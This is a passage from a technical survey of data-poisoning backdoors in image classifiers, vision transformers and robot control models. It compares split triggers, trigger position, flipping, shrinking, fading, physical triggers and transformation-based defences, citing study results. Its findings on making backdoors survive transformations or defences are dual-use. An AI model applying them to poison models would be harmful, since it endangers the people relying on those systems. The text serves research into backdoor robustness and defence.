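A single bar can work far better if the network has learned that bar separately. *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the four-bar trigger to split it among four attackers. Each attacker poisoned images with only one bar, so no training image carried the whole trigger, and the server combined the results. The study covered MNIST, CIFAR-10, a larger image collection called Tiny ImageNet, and a set of loan records in which the trigger was unusual values in six fields.

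When the attackers took part in every round of training, the whole trigger succeeded more often than any single piece on all four datasets, and it reached a high success rate sooner. Xie and colleagues plot the single-piece results as curves without giving exact figures, but they note that the whole trigger could do well even when some of its pieces had low success rates. In one MNIST example, the network still classified a handwritten 4 correctly when any one of the four bars was added, but classified it as a 2, the attacker's target, when all four were added. Heatmaps of the pixels that most influenced the decision showed that the network relied on the trigger area only when all four bars were present.

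Lian and colleagues repeated the split with 60 networks and got a different result. The whole trigger again usually worked best, but a single bar came close to it. The table gives the median ratio of the best single bar's success to the whole trigger's. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and a convolutional network scans an image with small filters.

| Dataset and network | Trained on all four bars | Trained on single bars |
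|---|---:|---:|
| MNIST, simple network | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| Fashion-MNIST, simple network | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional network | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| All networks | 0.19 | 0.86 |

In 19 of the 60 networks trained on single bars, one bar alone succeeded at least 80% of the time. Adding the other three bars to the best one raised success by a median of 13.2 percentage points, compared with 76.0 points in the networks trained on all four. Lian and colleagues conclude that training on pieces produces several partly working triggers instead of a single composite one. The ratios exclude networks in which even the whole trigger succeeded less than half the time. The whole trigger fell short of 80% success in 17 of the 60 networks trained on single bars, compared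 with 3 of the 60 trained on all four.

In another set of networks, each attacker used two neighbouring bars, and the median ratio was 0.62. The ratio was 0.86 with one bar per poisoned image and 0.19 with four, so a single bar worked less well when the training images contained more of the trigger. As with fading, how much of a trigger can be missing depends heavily on the training data. A network trained only on complete triggers has no examples linking a single bar to the target class.

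The digit that changed only with all four bars is hard to reconcile with the ratio of 0.94 on MNIST, but the two results measure different things. Xie and colleagues show individual images, while Lian and colleagues report the best bar over a whole test set. The training schedules also differed, and only 3 of the 10 small convolutional networks that Lian and colleagues trained on single MNIST bars ended with a whole-trigger success rate of at least 80%.

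Results from other kinds of data are also mixed. *More is Better (Mostly)* (2022) split triggers among attackers for networks that classify graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. On one dataset, the whole trigger did at least as well as any piece, and some pieces had much lower success. On the other two, the pieces did about as well as the whole, except with one type of network.

#### Did splitting make the attack stronger?

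Xie and colleagues reported that the split attack was more effective and longer lasting than an ordinary one, in which a single attacker uses the whole trigger. On MNIST, the split backdoor still had 89% success 50 rounds after the attack, compared with 21% for the ordinary one. The attacks differed in the number of attackers as well as the trigger, since four participants sent poisoned updates in the split attack.

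Lian and colleagues separated the effect of splitting the trigger from that of the number of poisoned updates on CIFAR-10, using a schedule close to the original. After 100 rounds of clean training, the split attack's success rate was 8.5 points higher than that of one attacker who had used the whole trigger once, in line with the original finding. But when four attackers each used the whole trigger, their success rate was 22.8 points higher than the single attacker's. One attacker who acted four times came within 6.1 points of those four. The advantage in this setting thus came from the number of poisoned updates. Splitting the trigger lowered the four attackers' success rate by roughly 14 points, more than half of their gain over the single attacker.

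The distance between the pieces also matters, but the two studies disagree about how. Xie and colleagues found low success on images when the bars were in the four corners, and suggested that the network's small filters could not connect marks so far apart. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Lian and colleagues found that moving the bars to the corners raised the success of the split backdoor by 28.5 points, measured after 100 rounds of clean training. The same move raised the success of the backdoor trained on all four bars by only 2.3 points. On the small convolutional networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, however, the split backdoor's success was about 63 points lower than the unsplit one's when the bars were in the corners. If single bars act as triggers on their own, a network does not have to connect them, which would explain why distance did no harm on CIFAR-10. It would not explain the failures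 on the smaller networks, where Lian and colleagues suspect that the attackers trained too briefly.

Partly working triggers also make defences harder to test, because a repair might disable the whole trigger but leave one bar active. Lian and colleagues checked 15 papers for tests of single pieces and found none. In their own test, they used the search method of Wang and colleagues to find a working trigger, then retrained the network to ignore it. Whole-trigger success fell to between 12% and 58%, and the single bars also weakened. No network stopped responding to the whole trigger but still responded to a single bar.

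### Triggers that need every part

A backdoor could in principle respond only when every part of the trigger is present. Lian and colleagues defined a test for this in which the whole trigger must succeed at least 80% of the time and every incomplete version at most 20%. Across the networks trained on one, two or four bars per image, 156 met the first condition and none met the second.

A likely reason is that, in ordinary poisoning, no training image combines an incomplete trigger with the image's correct label, so the network can fit the data with a rule that also responds to some incomplete triggers.

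Training can make a backdoor more selective. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020) gives every image its own trigger and trains the network to ignore triggers made for other images. The attack succeeded almost 100% of the time with the matching trigger. When an image carried a trigger made for a different image, the network still gave the correct label 88.2% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 96.8% on GTSRB. Some of the remaining errors are probably mistakes the network would make without any trigger.

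That experiment swapped whole triggers rather than removing parts of them, so it is only indirect evidence about incomplete triggers. It shows that a network can learn to ignore a pattern on one image even though the same pattern works as a trigger on another. Lin and colleagues call this strictness exclusivity, and cite BELT, a 2023 attack that deliberately increases it. The 156 networks' tolerance for missing bars may therefore reflect ordinary poisoning more than any fixed limit on what a backdoor can learn.

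## Moving, flipping and rescaling the trigger

A trigger can be complete and fully opaque and still fail because it is in the wrong place. As in their contrast test, Li and colleagues used CIFAR-10, two convolutional networks (VGG-19 and ResNet-34), and a 3-by-3 black-and-grey patch that was always in the bottom right corner of the poisoned images. This time they changed only the patch's position. Moving it two or three pixels, less than a tenth of the image's width, cut attack success from 100% to below 50%.

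A patch three pixels wide that moves three pixels sideways no longer overlaps the planted trigger. The result is still surprising, because a convolutional network applies the same small filters all over an image, which should help it recognise a pattern anywhere. *TrojViT* (2022) describes backdoors in these networks as insensitive to position for that reason.

### Flipping the image

The owner of a network does not know where a hidden trigger might be, but can change every image before the network classifies it. Li and colleagues tested this as a defence, starting with a left-right flip. The flip moves a patch from the bottom right corner to the bottom left and mirrors the pattern inside it.

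The three triggers were an opaque black-and-white patch, the same patch at opacity 0.2, and a faint symmetric pattern from the label-consistent attack by Turner and colleagues. That attack adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. The table gives attack success for normally trained networks and includes results for a second kind of change, shrinking.

| Trigger | Network | Unchanged | Flipped | Shrunk by 2 pixels | Shrunk by 4 pixels |
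|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Opaque patch | VGG-19 | 100.0% | 1.1% | 22.7% | 1.6% |
| Opaque patch | ResNet-34 | 100.0% | 0.8% | 14.9% | 1.5% |
| Faint patch | VGG-19 | 100.0% | 0.9% | 40.8% | 1.8% |
| Faint patch | ResNet-34 | 100.0% | 0.8% | 18.2% | 1.8% |
| Symmetric pattern | VGG-19 | 95.6% | 95.7% | 67.1% | 3.7% |
| Symmetric pattern | ResNet-34 | 98.7% | 98.8% | 24.2% | 4.8% |

The flip disabled both patches, leaving success at this study's floor of about 1%. Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

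The symmetric pattern looks the same after a flip, and the attack's success hardly changed. The flip also mirrored the animal or vehicle in these images, but this did not disturb the backdoor. A flip therefore works as a defence only if it changes the trigger.

### Shrinking the image and padding it

Li and colleagues also shrank each image by a few pixels and placed it at random on a black background of the original size. With a 4-pixel shrink, this changes a triggered CIFAR-10 image in three ways:

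- The picture goes from 32 to 28 pixels across, and the patch from 3 pixels to about 2.6. Each new pixel is a weighted average of old ones, so the patch also becomes blurred.
- Four columns and four rows of black pixels fill the remaining space. The random placement decides how many go on each side.
- The patch ends up between zero and four pixels from the right edge, and between zero and four from the bottom edge.

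Only one of the 25 possible placements leaves the patch in the corner. If all placements are equally likely and the shrunken patch still worked in the corner, attack success would be about 4 points above the floor. For the opaque patch, it was at most about half a point above, so the smaller, blurred copy of that patch seems to fail even in the corner.

An image shrunk by 2 pixels can be placed in nine positions when it is padded. The opaque patch succeeded on 22.7% of images with VGG-19 and 14.9% with ResNet-34, roughly the rates expected if the attack worked in one or two of those positions. Shrinking and padding change the trigger's size, sharpness and position together, so these results do not separate the effects of the three changes.

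By contrast, random noise did little to protect ResNet-34. Noise with a standard deviation of 20 brightness levels reduced clean accuracy to 36.4%, but the opaque patch still succeeded on every image when it was in the right place, even though the noise covered the patch too. Changes in hue, contrast, brightness and saturation also left its success at 100%.

### How position can matter to a convolutional network

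A convolutional network slides each filter, a small grid of weights, over the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. If a pattern moves three pixels to the left, the filter's response to it moves by the same amount. Many networks then average each filter's responses over the whole image (global average pooling). In theory, this removes all information about where the pattern was.

Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) explain in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* that the theory fails at the edges of the image. For example, a filter three pixels wide can copy each pixel's brightness one place to the left. If the only bright pixel is at the right edge, its copy stays inside the image and the average response is above zero, but if that pixel is at the left edge, its copy falls outside and the average is zero. The average response therefore carries information about location.

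Kayhan and van Gemert showed that even a tiny network can exploit this. Their network had one layer with a single 5-by-5 filter and kept only the filter's highest response, yet it learned to distinguish perfectly between images with a patch in the top left corner and images with the identical patch in the bottom right.

In deeper networks, each layer carries the edge effect further inward. To measure this, the researchers placed small photographs on black backgrounds and widened the border around them. ResNet-18 could still distinguish the two locations with a border of 128 pixels. That is farther than any pixel lies from an edge in a standard 224-pixel image, where the maximum is 112 pixels, or in a CIFAR-10 image, where it is 16. A network limited to 33-pixel windows could not distinguish the locations far from the edge, as this explanation predicts.

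*Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) explains how information about location can remain after averaging. Averaging reduces each filter's response map to a single number, but the pattern of numbers across filters can still encode position.

#### Checking the explanation against the networks

Some convolutional networks can use position more simply, because they end in fully connected layers that can give each location its own weights. In the ResNet-34 and VGG-19 networks that Li and colleagues tested, the dependence on position must arise earlier. ResNet-34 uses global average pooling before its final layer. VGG-19 halves the width of its internal image five times, which reduces a CIFAR-10 picture from 32 positions across to one before the final layers.

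Edge effects and the steps that halve the resolution are both possible sources of a network's sensitivity to position. Halving groups neighbouring pixels together, so moving a patch by one pixel can change the groups it falls into. Kayhan and van Gemert mention earlier evidence that this also makes networks sensitive to position.

*Dynamic Backdoors with Global Average Pooling* (Koffas, Picek and Conti, 2022) tests the effect of trigger position more directly. They built each network in two versions, with and without the averaging step, and repeated every experiment ten times. For CIFAR-10, the trigger was an 8-by-8 square with a random pattern, placed in the upper left corner, the middle or the lower right corner. Both versions reached 90% success only when the training and test positions matched. Averaging raised success to 33% for three of the mismatched pairs, and much heavier poisoning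 improved it little further.

The same change made a large difference in a network that recognises spoken commands. Without averaging, a short tone triggered the backdoor only at its training position, but with averaging it worked at the beginning, middle or end of the recording, regardless of where it had been in training.

On Kayhan and van Gemert's account, the earlier layers of the image network had already built the trigger's location into the filters' responses, where averaging could not remove it. This fits the results better than Koffas and colleagues' suggestion that the filters had discarded spatial information before the averaging, because a network without spatial information could not have treated the three positions so differently.

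The corner patches might be a special case, since they touch the edge of the image. In *PASTA*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) also trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with a 3-by-3 patch in the centre, then tested the patch at all 900 possible positions. Whether the training position was the centre or the top left corner, success was high only at that exact position and averaged about 10% across all positions. Success of 100% at one position and a floor of 10% at the other 899 would give almost the same average.

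This small network had fully connected layers, so it could have used position directly. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the test with ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Averaged over the shifted positions, the attack succeeded 5.0% of the time with a 3-by-3 patch and 7.5% with a 9-by-9 patch. Both patches worked only close to where they had been placed in training.

These experiments show that convolutional networks can use position and that their backdoors often depend on it. They do not prove that edge effects cause this dependence. Proof would require moving the trigger in a backdoored network built without edge effects, and Kayhan and van Gemert studied only networks without backdoors.

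### Training with transformed triggers

Training does little to make a network ignore a trigger's position. Li and colleagues shifted their training images by up to four pixels, a common way to make a classifier more robust, but they added the patch after the shift, so it always covered the same nine pixels. A network could therefore fit the training data equally well whether it learned to detect the patch only there or anywhere in the image.

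To see whether training could remove this dependence, they trained new networks on poisoned images that had been randomly flipped, shrunk by up to four pixels and padded. For the tests on transformed images, they also transformed the clean training images the same way, because the black borders from the padding could otherwise have become a trigger.

On both networks, the opaque patch now succeeded on 100% of images, whether they were unchanged, flipped, or shrunk by two or four pixels. The faint patch succeeded on at least 98.7%. VGG-19 and ResNet-34 can therefore learn backdoors that still work when the trigger moves, so their design does not force a backdoor to depend on position.

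The symmetric pattern benefited less. On VGG-19, its success rate after a 4-pixel shrink rose from 3.7% to 90.9%, but on unchanged images it fell from 95.6% to 86.0%. Li and colleagues attribute this to too few poisoned images. The symmetric pattern was on 1,250 images, a quarter of one class, while the opaque patch was on a quarter of the whole training set.

A more variable trigger probably needs more poisoned examples. *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering* (2021) describes a similar result from earlier research, in which a fixed trigger position gave higher attack success when there was little poisoned data, but random positions worked better when there was more.

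Attack success still dropped sharply when Li and colleagues shrank test images by more than the four pixels used in training. As with opacity, the range of triggers in the training data largely determined which altered triggers worked.

#### What changed inside the networks

Li and colleagues mapped which pixels most influenced each decision. In the ordinary backdoored networks, these were mainly the trigger's pixels when the image was unchanged, but the outline of the pictured object after shrinking and padding. In the networks trained on transformed triggers, the trigger remained the main influence in both cases.

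The researchers also used 100 images to compare which internal channels contributed most to the decision. The ordinary networks used much the same channels for an image with a displaced trigger as for an image with no trigger. Most of the network therefore appears to process the image as if the patch were not there. The displaced patch does not seem to activate the backdoor weakly and then be outweighed by evidence for the correct label.

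#### Flipping and shrinking as a defence

Flipping and shrinking take almost no computing time and require no knowledge of the trigger. They work well if the attacker kept the trigger in one place while training the network, but poorly if the attacker varied the trigger in the same ways during training.

A stronger transformation could go beyond the range the attacker used, but the owner does not know that range. It would also reduce clean accuracy, which a 4-pixel shrink already lowered by 2.5 to 4.3 percentage points in these tests. High attack success after a flip is ambiguous, because the trigger may be symmetric or the attacker may have trained on flipped copies.

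### Vision transformers

A vision transformer uses the same calculation to convert each tile of an image into numbers before it compares the tiles. A trigger that exactly fills one tile should therefore produce similar numbers if it is moved to fill another, although the network also receives each tile's position.

Liu and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with a network that divides each image into 196 tiles of 16 by 16 pixels. They trained it with a tile-sized trigger and then tried the trigger in every tile. The faint triggers add a pattern to the image instead of replacing its pixels, and the table gives their strength relative to the standard one.

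| Trigger | Position in training | Average success over all tiles |
|---|---|---:|
| Opaque | Centre | 99.3% |
| Faint, half strength | Centre | 67.0% |
| Faint, standard strength | Centre | 79.8% |
| Faint, four times standard strength | Centre | 98.9% |
| Faint, standard strength | Either of two opposite corners | 68.8% |

The opaque trigger worked almost everywhere, unlike in convolutional networks. Tolerance to movement also depended on the trigger's strength, so a faded trigger may have to be closer to its training position. Even triggers planted in the centre did worse when moved to the four corner tiles. A faint trigger planted in the top left tile worked well only in that tile's row or column.

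But moving the trigger can still make the attack fail on vision transformers. Liu and colleagues also adapted the ordinary BadNets patch to fill one tile. On ImageNet, it succeeded on 99.9% of images at its training position but averaged only 1.2% over all tiles. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 99.7% and 14.5%, only slightly above the usual floor of 10%. If the patch was trained near a corner, that could explain part of the gap between it and the opaque trigger in the table, since corner triggers generalised poorly in the other tests.

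The comparison with convolutional networks is also uneven, because Liu and colleagues moved the trigger one pixel at a time in those networks but one whole tile at a time in the transformer. A trigger that moves by half a tile falls across two tiles, and neither contains the pattern from training. *One Pixel is All I Need* (2024) found that triggers at the centre of a tile consistently succeeded more often than those at its edges, which gives some reason to expect that moving a trigger by part of a tile would have a different effect from moving it by a whole one. Real movement seldom matches the tile grid, so these averages may overstate how well the trigger would work after it moves.

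*Megatron* (2024) tested smaller displacements on vision transformers. The attack succeeded at least 85% of the time when the trigger was moved from its training position within a six-tile area.

### Photographs of real triggers

Li and colleagues printed CIFAR-10 images with the patch on them and photographed the prints from near and far. The ordinary backdoored network labelled every photograph correctly. The network trained on transformed triggers labelled all of them "deer", the target class. It did the same with photographs of objects unlike those in CIFAR-10.

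The photographs agree with the digital results, but they are a small demonstration on selected images, with no measured success rate. The patch also differed in several ways between the two distances, so the photographs do not show which difference disabled the ordinary backdoor.

Lin and colleagues had more success in the camera tests described earlier, where their larger stickers and more opaque sheets activated the backdoor, although their networks were trained only on digital triggers of a fixed strength. They also reported no success rates for these tests.

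Position may explain part of the difference between the two studies. A tinted sheet that covers the whole frame looks much the same if the camera moves sideways. A large sticker is more likely than a small one to cover where the training trigger was. Neither study varied position separately from size and distance, so this is a guess.

The Post-it test by Gu and colleagues also fits the results on transformed triggers. In their training images, the square moved and changed size with the sign, although they weren't trying to make the backdoor tolerate such changes.

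In the most detailed recent camera test, *CIS-BA* (2025) planted backdoors in two object detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv8, using the arrangement of several objects as the trigger instead of a single pattern. The attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time in four videos with varied lighting, angles and distances. In two more videos, with more extreme angles and longer distances, success was 5% lower. The trigger may have kept working so well because a change of camera angle can move all the objects in the frame while leaving much of their arrangement recognisable.

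### Robots

Some robots use a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Attack success here usually means the share of tasks that the robot fails when the trigger is present. Robots also fail some tasks without a trigger, so this share is again above zero even when the trigger has no effect.

In *TrustVLA* (2026), BadVLA, an existing backdoor attack on these models, remained highly effective when the trigger changed in appearance, size or location. The defence being tested cut the attack's success rate by at least 86 percentage points in every case, so the rate must have been at least 86% without the defence.

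Other robot controllers take numerical readings instead of images, so a trigger can be a particular combination of values. *TrojanTO* (2025) randomly rescaled three such values by up to 5%. The attack's success rate fell from 98.0% to 89.7% on one simulated task and by no more than one percentage point on two others. Rescaling by 1% lowered it by at most one point on all three tasks.

*FlowHijack* (2026) tested changes in a trigger object's position, size and orientation separately, but only in simulation. The trigger was an upside-down cup in the scene, and the robot ran on the π0 model. Without the trigger, the backdoored robot completed 94% to 98% of its tasks.

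| Change to the cup | Attack success |
|---|---:|
| Upside down, at any of three positions | at least 95% |
| Upside down, at 50% to 200% of its original size | above 95% |
| Upside down, at 1% of its original size | 21% |
| Upright | about 10% |
| Lying on its side | about 10% |

Moving the cup weakened the backdoor much less than moving the patch did in the CIFAR-10 networks. *FlowHijack* attributes this to a general representation of the object that does not depend on exact coordinates. However, only three positions were tested, and the tests with a tiny cup suggest that the object still has to be large enough to recognise. Turning the cup upright almost disabled the trigger, but moving it or doubling its size did not.

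## Why success can look gradual when each prediction flips sharply

As the white square used as the trigger faded, attack success on CIFAR-10 fell to 84%, then 46%, then 16%. The classifier gives each image one label, which either is the target class or is not, so each image's prediction changes abruptly. The success rate across the test set falls gradually because different images change label at different opacities.

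### The target margin of one image

The target margin is the target class's score minus the highest score of any other class. These invented scores show how the label for a picture of a frog might change as a white square becomes more opaque.

| Opacity | Truck score (target) | Frog score (highest other) | Target margin | Label |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 7.0 | −5.0 | Frog |
| 0.4 | 3.5 | 6.5 | −3.0 | Frog |
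| 0.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 | −0.5 | Frog |
| 0.6 | 8.0 | 5.5 | +2.5 | Truck |

Both scores change steadily, but the label changes only once, when the margin crosses zero between opacities of 0.5 and 0.6. The opacity at that crossing is the image's threshold. The label flips sharply because it is whichever class has the highest score, so nothing inside the network has to change suddenly.

Attack success is the share of images with a positive margin. If five images have opacity thresholds of 0.42, 0.47, 0.52, 0.55 and 0.63, success is 0% at opacity 0.4, 40% at 0.5, 80% at 0.6 and 100% at 0.7. With thousands of images, each step is too small to see, so the curve looks smooth. If all five thresholds were 0.52, success would jump from 0% to 100% at that opacity.

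A success rate of 46% at half opacity therefore means that 46% of the test pictures flipped, not that each picture had a 46% chance of flipping. The same image file normally gets the same label each time, but repeated photographs of one sticker could get different labels because the light and camera angle vary slightly.

### Thresholds behind the CIFAR-10 curve

Lin and colleagues report success rates for whole test sets but not the thresholds of individual images. Their white-square curve for the network trained at opacity 1.0 can still be used to estimate how those thresholds are spread. This estimate is not in their paper, and it assumes that each image flips at most once as the square becomes more opaque and that the floor stays at 10%, or 1,000 of the 10,000 test images.

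The usual correction for the floor gives the share of the other 9,000 images that have flipped. At opacity 0.5, this is (46.5 − 10) / 90, or about 41%.

| Opacity | Measured success | Flipped so far | Newly flipped images |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 10.3% | 0.3% | 25 |
| 0.4 | 15.7% | 6% | 543 |
| 0.5 | 46.5% | 41% | 3,081 |
| 0.6 | 84.4% | 83% | 3,790 |
| 0.7 | 97.0% | 97% | 1,262 |
| 0.8 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 252 |
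| 0.9 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 38 |
| 1.0 | 100.0% | over 99.9% | 7 |

About three quarters of the thresholds lie between 0.4 and 0.6. They roughly follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.08. Under that distribution, 0.3%, 7%, 40%, 84% and 99% of images would flip at opacities of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The fit is worse at opacity 0.8, where the distribution would leave about two images unflipped but 47 remain, so a small group of images needs a nearly opaque square.

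Images could differ in their thresholds for at least two reasons. Some show their true class very clearly, so flipping the prediction takes a stronger trigger. The brightness under the square also varies, so the same opacity changes some images more than others. The averages cannot separate these causes.

The estimates assume a floor of 10%. Replacing it with 9.87%, the success rate measured at opacity 0.1, changes every estimate by less than 0.2 percentage points.

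The assumption that each image flips only once is less secure. Success rose at every step of this curve, but the total can rise even if some images flip back. With other triggers, many images did flip back. Lin and colleagues trained one CelebA network on slightly warped images, with the warping strength set to 0.4. Its success rate was 98.9% at a test strength of 0.6, 44.4% at 1.0 and 85.4% at 1.6. A single threshold for each image cannot explain this curve, because at least 54% of the test images must have left the target class between strengths 0.6 and 1.0.

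Success can also look gradual because networks differ from each other. The square's curve comes from one network, so its width reflects differences between images. Averaging the curves of several networks with different halfway points would make it even wider.

### A model that gives the curve exactly

Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, analysed a case simple enough to calculate. Their classifier has two classes. It multiplies each pixel value by a learned weight, adds the results, and chooses the target class if the total is above zero. The trigger is a fixed pattern, added to the image at strength α. For an image from the other class, the total is

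α·h − e

Here h is the classifier's response to the trigger at strength 1, and e is the image's own evidence for its true class. The image flips when α passes e/h. If e follows a normal distribution with mean ē and standard deviation σ, the attack success rate is

Φ((α·h − ē) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. This is a smooth S-shaped curve, although every decision in the model is all or nothing. The thresholds have a mean of ē/h and a standard deviation of σ/h. As σ approaches zero, the curve becomes a single step.

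The model also helps explain why a backdoor trained on a strong trigger needs a strong trigger at test time. Flynn and colleagues show that poisoned images with a very strong trigger are easy to classify, so training gives the trigger less weight. This makes h smaller, which raises every threshold. They found the same pattern in ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-10 classes, averaged over 25 runs. With the test trigger fixed at strength 0.5, success rose with the strength of the training trigger, peaked and then declined.

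For least squares, a common training method, their formulas also give the approximate position of the halfway point. Least squares fits the total to −1 for the other class and +1 for the target class. With a strong training trigger, the average total for poisoned images approaches +1, and if the two classes are easy to separate, the average for clean images of the other class approaches −1. The total then crosses zero when the trigger is at about half its training strength. When the classes are harder to separate, it crosses zero at a lower strength.

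This last step goes beyond what the paper states. It fits the white square, whose halfway point was at 45% to 54% of the training opacity, but not the Hello Kitty overlay, whose halfway point was at 63% to 72%. A model with two classes and no hidden layers is only a rough guide to ResNet-18.

#### A steeper curve when the network learns a detector

Deep networks also learn their own features, which can make the transition steeper. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) modeled this by adding a term to a linear classifier that squares the input's component along a learned direction. In their analysis, training on poisoned data makes this term detect the trigger. The trigger's effect on the total score then grows with the fourth power of its strength, compared with the second power in the linear classifier.

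These powers apply when the attacker strengthens the trigger in both training and testing, so they don't describe how success falls as the trigger for a fixed backdoor fades. For a classifier with 93% clean accuracy and very few poisoned images, their formulas imply that raising success from 60% to 90% takes a trigger 1.85 times as strong without the detector and 1.36 times as strong with it. In an MNIST test with 1% of one class poisoned and a trigger of strength 1, success was 15% without the detector and 97% with it.

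In the model, when clean accuracy is 93%, attack success starts at about 7%, the classifier's ordinary error rate, and levels off at about 98.5%. The remaining images have such strong evidence for their true class that their predictions do not flip at any trigger strength. This upper limit arises because training relies less on the trigger as the trigger becomes stronger. The limit need not apply to an already trained network when only the trigger used at test time is strengthened.

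### Fading follows a straight line, but moving does not

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so it can be treated as a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. As the trigger's opacity rises from 0 to 1, the blending formula moves that point in a straight line from the clean image to the image with the opaque trigger. Increasing the amplitude of the wave trigger also moves the point in a straight line, until some pixels reach pure black or white.

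The margin may not change steadily along a straight path through the pixels, because the network's response can be nonlinear. However, *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) reports an argument from earlier work that a nearly perfect backdoor acts as an affine map (a weighted sum plus a constant). If this holds along the whole path, the margin changes at an almost constant rate and crosses zero once. The argument may not hold for backdoors that a network has only partly learned.

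Moving a trigger takes the image off this line. The example in the table is a white square of 3 by 3 pixels on a black greyscale image, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. The table gives the straight-line distance (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes) between the image with the planted trigger and several altered versions.

| Alteration | Pixels changed | Distance from the planted-trigger image |
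|---|---:|---:|
| Faded to half opacity | 9 | 1.5 |
| Moved sideways by one pixel | 6 | 2.4 |
| Removed | 9 | 3.0 |
| Moved sideways by two pixels | 12 | 3.5 |
| Moved sideways by three pixels | 18 | 4.2 |

Moving the square by two pixels changes the image more than removing it does. A person sees the same square in nearly the same place, but most of the planted pixels are no longer white and several others now are. This makes it less surprising that a shift of two or three pixels cut success to below 50% in the tests by Li and colleagues. Pixel distance is only part of the explanation, because a network that recognised the square anywhere would be unaffected by the shift.

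Fading a trigger and moving it also produce different success curves. Opacity can change in arbitrarily small steps, and the altered image always lies between the clean one and the fully triggered one. A digital patch normally moves by whole pixels, so a 3-by-3-pixel patch moved along one axis has only two positions between full overlap and none. With so few positions, the curve can drop abruptly even if different images flip at different distances. Success also need not keep falling as the distance grows, since the trigger may happen to work better at a farther position than at a nearer one.

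Resizing and warping also move the input off the straight line. This fits the uneven decline in attack success as the bomb picture shrank, and the rise and fall in success as warping increased.

Coarse steps in trigger strength can make other curves look abrupt. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with the strongest setting of Lin and colleagues' colour-reduction trigger, the attack had a success rate of 10.7% two steps below that setting, 24.1% one step below and almost 100% at the full setting. Nearly all the images flipped within the last two steps, but nobody measured the success rate between steps.

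### What happens inside the network

If the label changes suddenly only because the classifier picks the highest score, earlier parts of the network should respond gradually as the trigger fades. Lin and colleagues looked for this gradual response in the neurons most involved in the backdoor. A neuron is one of the network's internal units, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given image.

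They used an existing method to identify these neurons in two networks, one trained at opacity 0.4 and the other at 1.0. They then compared activations for clean and triggered images at test opacities of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. Activations rose with the trigger's opacity, and the triggered images became easier to separate from the clean ones. The separation was weaker in the network trained at 1.0, which fits that network's poorer response to faded triggers. The pattern remained when they replaced ReLU, the function that sets negative activations to zero, with the smoother sigmoid.

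The overlap between clean and triggered images' activations is what we would expect if the opacity needed to flip the prediction varied from image to image. At an intermediate opacity, some triggered images already produce activations unlike those of any clean image, while others still activate these neurons within the clean range. However, Lin and colleagues compare whole distributions and don't check whether the images with the highest activations are the ones that flip.

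The paper also includes a two-dimensional map of the values entering the network's last layer. Images with an opaque trigger formed a tight group, and those with a half-opaque trigger were more scattered. The paper gives the trigger opacity used to train the mapped network as 0.5 in one place and 1.0 in another, so the map is weaker evidence than the activations.

Higher activation alone does not prove that these neurons cause the change of label. *UNICORN* (2023) tested this more directly by splitting the activations of a backdoored ResNet-18 into those tied to the backdoor and the rest. It kept the backdoor activations at their values for triggered images and altered the others using 100 randomly chosen clean images. The network still chose the target class 95.3% of the time, so the backdoor activations were nearly sufficient on their own. The test used the trigger at full strength, so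 it doesn't show how far the activations could fall before individual labels changed.

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) is consistent with this explanation. It concludes that a backdoor succeeds when triggered data are well separated, in probability, from clean data. This separation varies by degree, even though each prediction is a discrete label.

A faded trigger apparently gives the backdoor's neurons a weaker signal. A displaced trigger may give them almost none, which would fit Li and colleagues' finding that channel activity looked clean after they moved the patch.

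### How far an altered trigger can stray

Feng and colleagues based a condition for success on distance inside the network. A network's representation of an image is the list of numbers from which it calculates the class scores. Images that look alike can have very different representations, and vice versa.

Suppose the target class wins by a margin M at some representation, and no class score changes by more than L per unit of distance in the surrounding region. An altered trigger then shifts the representation by a distance d.

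1. The target class's score falls by at most L × d.
2. The highest other score rises by at most L × d.
3. The margin therefore shrinks by at most 2 × L × d.

The target class still wins as long as

2 × L × d < M

With L = 1 and M = 6, any image whose representation lies within 3 units of the starting point still receives the target label.

To apply this to many images, Feng and colleagues use the average representation of images with the planted trigger as the starting point. Images with an altered trigger are scattered around their own average. Suppose the two averages are 1 unit apart and 95% of the images with the altered trigger lie within 1.5 units of their own average. Those images are then at most 2.5 units from the starting point. Since 2 × 1 × 2.5 = 5, which is less than 6, the altered trigger must succeed on at least 95% of images.

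The condition suggests why success barely changes when an opaque trigger starts to fade. The margins shrink, but no labels change while the representations stay well inside the safe distance. Success begins to fall only once some images have no margin left.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary for an altered trigger to work, because it assumes the worst case, in which the target's score falls as fast as possible while its strongest rival's score rises as fast as possible. Real changes are seldom so unfavourable. For example, a more opaque trigger may move the representation a long way in a direction that increases the target margin, in which case the attack becomes more reliable as the distance grows.

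The condition is of limited practical use because L is hard to find. Feng and colleagues do not estimate L for their networks, so they cannot predict the opacity or shift at which a given trigger will fail. The condition explains why closeness in the representation should matter, and their experiments test whether it does.

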